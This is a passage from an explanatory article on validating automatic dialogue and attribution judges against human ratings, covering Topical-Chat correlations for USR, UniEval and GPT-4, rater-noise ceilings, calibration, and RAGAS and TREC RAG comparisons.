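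- the size of the difference with a confidence interval, even if it isn't significant
- the smallest difference that would matter, and the power to detect it, calculated before the ratings came in
- every criterion and pair of systems tested, which comparison was the main one, and any correction
- the number of systems behind any correlation between system averages
- how much tuning each system received
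- where to find the individual ratings, with raters' names removed but a code for each rater kept, since nobody can otherwise check how much one person affected the result

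## Comparisons of human ratings with automatic judges

Having people rate thousands of replies is slow and expensive, so researchers have long looked for programs that predict the scores people would give. To test such a program, they need replies that people have already rated. Researchers have used the Topical-Chat ratings for this since 2020 and were still testing new programs on them in 2026.

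### How the test works

Researchers first average the three raters' scores for each reply on one criterion, such as coherence. The automatic judge then scores the same replies without access to the human scores. Finally, the researchers calculate the correlation between the two lists, usually Spearman's. (Correlations between the averages of whole systems are a separate and much weaker test.)

Studies don't always use the same replies. Mehri and Eskenazi used 300, leaving out the 60 reference replies because some of the measures they tested compare a reply with the reference. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) describes all 360, and takes the ratings from a file that Zhong and colleagues published with the new names for the criteria. Zhong and colleagues compare UniEval with figures for older measures that come from the 300 replies, but they don't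 say which set they used for UniEval. Small differences between studies' results may therefore reflect only the choice of replies.

### From USR to GPT-4

USR, Mehri and Eskenazi's measure, uses RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that they trained further on Topical-Chat. One part of USR hides each word of a reply in turn and estimates how likely that word was, to test whether the reply is natural and understandable. Other parts learn to tell the real reply to a conversation from a random one, and supply the scores for context, interest and knowledge use. A regression then combines these scores into one for overall quality, which correlated with the human scores at 0.42. The regression weights were fitted to the same human ratings, so this wasn't a fully independent test, though fitting only five weights is unlikely to have raised the correlation much.

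The best older measure was METEOR, which counts the words and synonyms that a reply shares with the reference reply. The main text gives METEOR a Spearman correlation of 0.34 with overall quality, but the appendix gives 0.39, because one of the two tables swaps the Spearman and Pearson headings. The paper's other tables match the appendix, so USR's lead over METEOR was probably only 0.03. With 300 replies, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.09.

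UniEval did better. Zhong and colleagues trained it on 30,000 artificial examples for each criterion, half good and half bad. It answers a question such as "Is this a coherent response given the dialogue history?", and its score is the probability of "yes" as a share of the probabilities of "yes" and "no":

s = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

UniEval's Spearman correlations with the human scores were 0.613 for coherence, 0.605 for engagingness, 0.575 for groundedness and 0.514 for naturalness. These averaged 0.577, compared with 0.403 for USR.

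The next automatic judges were general-purpose language models. G-Eval (2023) gives GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 a definition of the criterion and a list of steps to follow. *OpeNLGauge* (2025) lists an average of 0.588 for G-Eval with GPT-4, barely above UniEval, and 0.746 for GPT-4 without G-Eval's method.

Newer models haven't continued this trend. Choi and colleagues tested seven LLM judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and report Pearson correlations with the human scores:

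| Criterion | Seven LLM judges (2026) | UniEval (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.26–0.49 | 0.444 |
| Coherence | 0.21–0.30 | 0.595 |
| Engagingness | 0.31–0.48 | 0.557 |
| Groundedness | 0.40–0.54 | 0.536 |

It seems unlikely that GPT-4o is really worse than UniEval, a small 2022 model, at telling whether a reply follows from a conversation. UniEval had been trained on Topical-Chat, while the LLM judges had to give five scores at once, using a prompt with two conflicting scales and no separate space for the fact. The plain GPT-4 result, an average Pearson correlation of 0.770, also shows how much the set-up matters.

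### Good scores without the right information

Zhong and colleagues also trained separate versions of UniEval on one criterion each, then compared every version with the human scores on all four. These are Spearman correlations:

| Judge trained only for | Naturalness ratings | Coherence ratings | Engagingness ratings | Groundedness ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.547 | 0.458 | 0.528 | 0.266 |
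| Coherence | 0.468 | 0.607 | 0.474 | 0.235 |
| Engagingness | 0.427 | 0.477 | 0.596 | 0.431 |
| Groundedness | 0.153 | 0.117 | 0.318 | 0.511 |

Each judge does best on its own criterion, which is a good sign. But the engagingness judge also correlates at 0.431 with the groundedness ratings, almost as high as the 0.447 for the USR component chosen to measure groundedness. The raters' definition of interest made some overlap inevitable, and the training added more. Zhong and colleagues created examples of dull replies by having a small chatbot respond to a single sentence, without the fact. The judge could therefore learn to tell engaging replies from dull ones by whether they contain information.

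The naturalness judge correlates at 0.458 with the coherence ratings, well above USR's 0.377. This is surprising because, in the example that Zhong and colleagues give, its input contains only the evaluation question and the reply, not the conversation that the reply should continue. The correlation is probably high because the chatbot's replies were often garbled, and raters marked garbled replies down on nearly everything.

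An automatic judge could do well on these replies without measuring coherence or knowledge use. Suppose it only detects which of the 360 replies people wrote, and gives those a 1 and the chatbot's replies a 0. For knowledge use, the two kinds of human reply averaged 0.84 and the chatbot's replies 0.40. Given that gap and the level of agreement between raters, the detector's scores would correlate with the raters' averages at about 0.46. For understandability, the correlation would be about 0.54, higher than the 0.468 reached by UniEval, which was not trained on that criterion. But the detector could not help a developer compare the four chatbot settings, because it would give them all the same score.

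A high correlation with these ratings therefore shows that a judge can tell fluent, informative replies from the broken output of a small 2020 model. Developers now want to compare chatbots that are all fluent, and the test gives little evidence of whether a judge can do this.

Comparing automatic judges with these human ratings does not test how well the judges assess attribution, because the human "groundedness" scores measure only knowledge use. A judge that marked replies down for unsupported claims would correlate less with the human ratings.

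### The ceiling set by rater noise

Even a perfect judge couldn't reach a correlation of 1 with average human ratings, because those averages contain random error. If R is the reliability of the average, the highest expected correlation is √R. For coherence, two raters' scores on Topical-Chat correlated at 0.56, so the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of three raters a reliability of 3 × 0.56 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or 0.79. The highest expected correlation is therefore √0.79, or 0.89.

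A more practical standard is the correlation between a fourth rater's scores and the average of the other three. If the fourth rater agreed with the others as much as they agree with one another, this correlation would be √(Rr), where r is the correlation between two raters. The table compares both standards with the Spearman correlations for UniEval and USR.

| Criterion | Ceiling | A fourth rater | UniEval | USR |
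|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.514 | 0.325 |
| Coherence | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.613 | 0.377 |
| Engagingness | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.605 | 0.465 |
| Groundedness (knowledge use) | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.575 | 0.447 |

Noise in the ratings explains only a small part of UniEval's errors, since its scores are all far below their ceilings. UniEval comes close to a fourth rater on coherence but falls well short of one on knowledge use, the criterion on which people agreed most. Its correlations on the two criteria are similar, so someone who looked only at those might think UniEval about equally good at both.

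Plain GPT-4's average of 0.746 is higher than the fourth rater's, which would be about 0.69. One person's scores are noisy, so an automatic judge can be closer to the consensus than any individual. However, the ratings have been online since 2020, so newer models may have been trained on them.

These ceilings are probably too high for comparisons between similar chatbots, because raters would agree less on them. The formula also accounts only for random error. If all three raters overlook the same false statement, their agreement rises, which raises the ceiling for a judge that overlooks it too.

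### The right order at the wrong level

Correlation ignores a constant difference in level, so it can't show whether a judge is consistently too generous or too harsh. Llama 4 Scout, one of the judges that Choi and colleagues tested, had a correlation of 0.34 with human ratings of engagingness on Topical-Chat, but an alpha of −0.11, which is worse than chance. The usual explanation for such a gap is that the judge's scores are consistently higher or lower than people's.

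Choi and colleagues looked into these differences with item response theory, which researchers developed for school exams. An exam model estimates each student's ability from the answers. Here the replies take the place of students, and each slightly altered version of the prompt takes the place of an exam question. The probability that a judge gives a reply a score of at least k is:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b_k)])

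θ is the reply's underlying quality. b_k is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving k or more, and a is how sharply the judge separates better replies from worse ones. Choi and colleagues estimated θ from the judges' scores and again from people's. They then compared the typical θ of replies with the top score and replies with the bottom score. On Topical-Chat, this gap was 1.7 to 3.2 times as wide for the LLM judges as for people.

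They call this a calibration mismatch, meaning that judges and people rate the same quality on different scales, and suggest that rescaling the judges' scores may partly correct it. Scale can't be the whole problem on Topical-Chat, because the judges' scores correlate at no more than 0.30 with people's coherence scores, and shifting or stretching the judges' scores wouldn't change that correlation.

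A high correlation can also hide a bias towards one chatbot that changes the ranking. Suppose that people's attribution scores average 0.70 for chatbot A and 0.75 for chatbot B, with a standard deviation of 0.25 for each. A judge gives the same scores as people, except that it adds 0.10 to each of A's replies because of their style. The judge ranks A ahead, 0.80 to 0.75, although its scores have a correlation of 0.98 with the human scores across all the replies.

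### Human and automatic checks of attribution

Recent tests of attribution judges use current models, but mostly on question answering rather than conversation. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, had two experts score 50 answers from 0 to 1 for the share of claims that the retrieved text supported. The automatic judge was RAGAS, a tool that here used the language model GPT-5.1 to split each answer into claims and check each one.

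| Measure | The two experts | First expert and RAGAS | Second expert and RAGAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.956 | 0.830 | 0.771 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.674 | 0.464 | 0.400 |
| Scores within 0.1 of each other | 80% | 54% | Not given |
| Cohen's kappa (above or below 0.5) | 0.929 | 0.922 | Not given |

In their summary of the study, Levy and colleagues quote a correlation of 0.83 with RAGAS, the higher of the two results. Both correlations are high, but the experts agreed with each other considerably more than either did with RAGAS.

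RAGAS agreed with the first expert almost as closely as the second expert did, with a kappa of 0.922 compared with 0.929. A kappa of 0.922 is exactly what results if the first expert scored eight answers below 0.5, RAGAS scored seven below, and they disagreed about one. The experts' kappa of 0.929 fits eight and nine low scores, also with one disagreement. Both figures therefore depend on about eight bad answers, and one or two more disagreements would have lowered them sharply.

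The Kendall correlations, which depend only on the order of the scores, indicate weaker agreement than the Pearson correlations. If the scores were normally distributed, Kendall correlations of 0.464 and 0.400 would correspond to Pearson correlations of about 0.67 and 0.59. A few very low scores can raise Pearson's r, so RAGAS may be good at recognising answers with little support but less good at ranking the rest.

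Levy and colleagues had two language models compare answers from 12 versions of a system in pairs. The resulting ranking correlated at −0.36 with the ranking by RAGAS scores. The researchers had deliberately chosen answers with similar scores, and 79% of the judgments were ties, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that either ranking was backwards. But the two methods could easily lead someone to choose different versions when the versions are closely matched.

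RAGAS scores were also slightly higher than the experts', averaging 0.764 compared with 0.745 and 0.701. A team that required an average of 0.75 before release would have approved the system based on the RAGAS scores, but not based on either expert's.

Human scores aren't always better than those from automatic judges. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compares human and GPT-4o judgments of 45 submissions on 36 topics, from a shared evaluation of systems that answer from retrieved passages. For each sentence in an answer, the judge decided whether the cited passage gave full, partial or no support. People and GPT-4o disagreed mainly about partial support, where the boundary is hardest to define.

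The researchers then had another person and another language model, Llama 3.1, reassess cases where GPT-4o and the original human judge disagreed. Both agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original judge. Llama's agreement is weak evidence, because language models may make the same mistakes, but the second person's is stronger. Some of the original errors came from not reading the passage carefully. Human judges had marked sentences as unsupported when the passage fully supported them, and occasionally as fully supported when it contained nothing relevant. Labeling these sentences correctly would lower GPT-4o's correlation with the original human labels. The reassessment covered only disagreements, so it couldn't reveal errors that GPT-4o and the original judge shared.

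### Whether to replace human raters

The case for replacing human raters with automatic judges is strongest for attribution, which means checking whether a reply is supported by its source. This work is tedious for people, especially when the source is long, and crowd workers miss errors in confidently worded answers. An LLM judge can process every passage in full and score thousands of replies, enough to detect a gap of a few points between chatbots. Few teams could afford to have people rate that many. Other researchers can also rerun the same model and prompt, whereas the original raters are usually no longer available.

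A larger sample doesn't remove bias. If a judge favours one chatbot's style by 0.10, it will still do so after a million replies, and the narrow confidence interval will make the wrong ranking look certain. One likely source of bias is similarity between the judge and the chatbot. Mehri and Eskenazi warned about this in 2020, and advised developers to use USR for tuning a chatbot and alongside human ratings, but not to use it to claim that one method outperforms another. In the study by Levy and colleagues, GPT-5.1 both wrote and judged the answers. They argue that this couldn't favour any version of the system, because the same model wrote the answers for all of them. That is reasonable for comparing versions, but the scores themselves could still be too high.

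Engagingness is harder to rate automatically than groundedness. An automatic judge can check a reply against its source and be right when a person is wrong, as GPT-4o sometimes was. But if engagingness means how much someone liked the conversation, the researcher wants that person's own answer, which a judge can only predict. A judge that predicted past users' answers well might still fail with a new kind of chatbot or a different group of users.

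A team can also combine the two. It has the judge score a very large number of replies and people score a random subset, then corrects the judge's average by the difference found in the subset:

corrected average = judge's average on all replies + (human average − judge's average) on the subset

This correction removes any constant bias, and the team can apply it separately to each chatbot to remove bias towards particular chatbots too. If the judge's ratings vary as much as people's, a correlation of 0.83, which RAGAS had with the first expert, makes 200 human ratings as informative as about 590 would be alone. UniEval's correlation of 0.575 for groundedness makes them only as informative as about 235. Below 0.5, the correction gives a less precise answer than the 200 human ratings alone.
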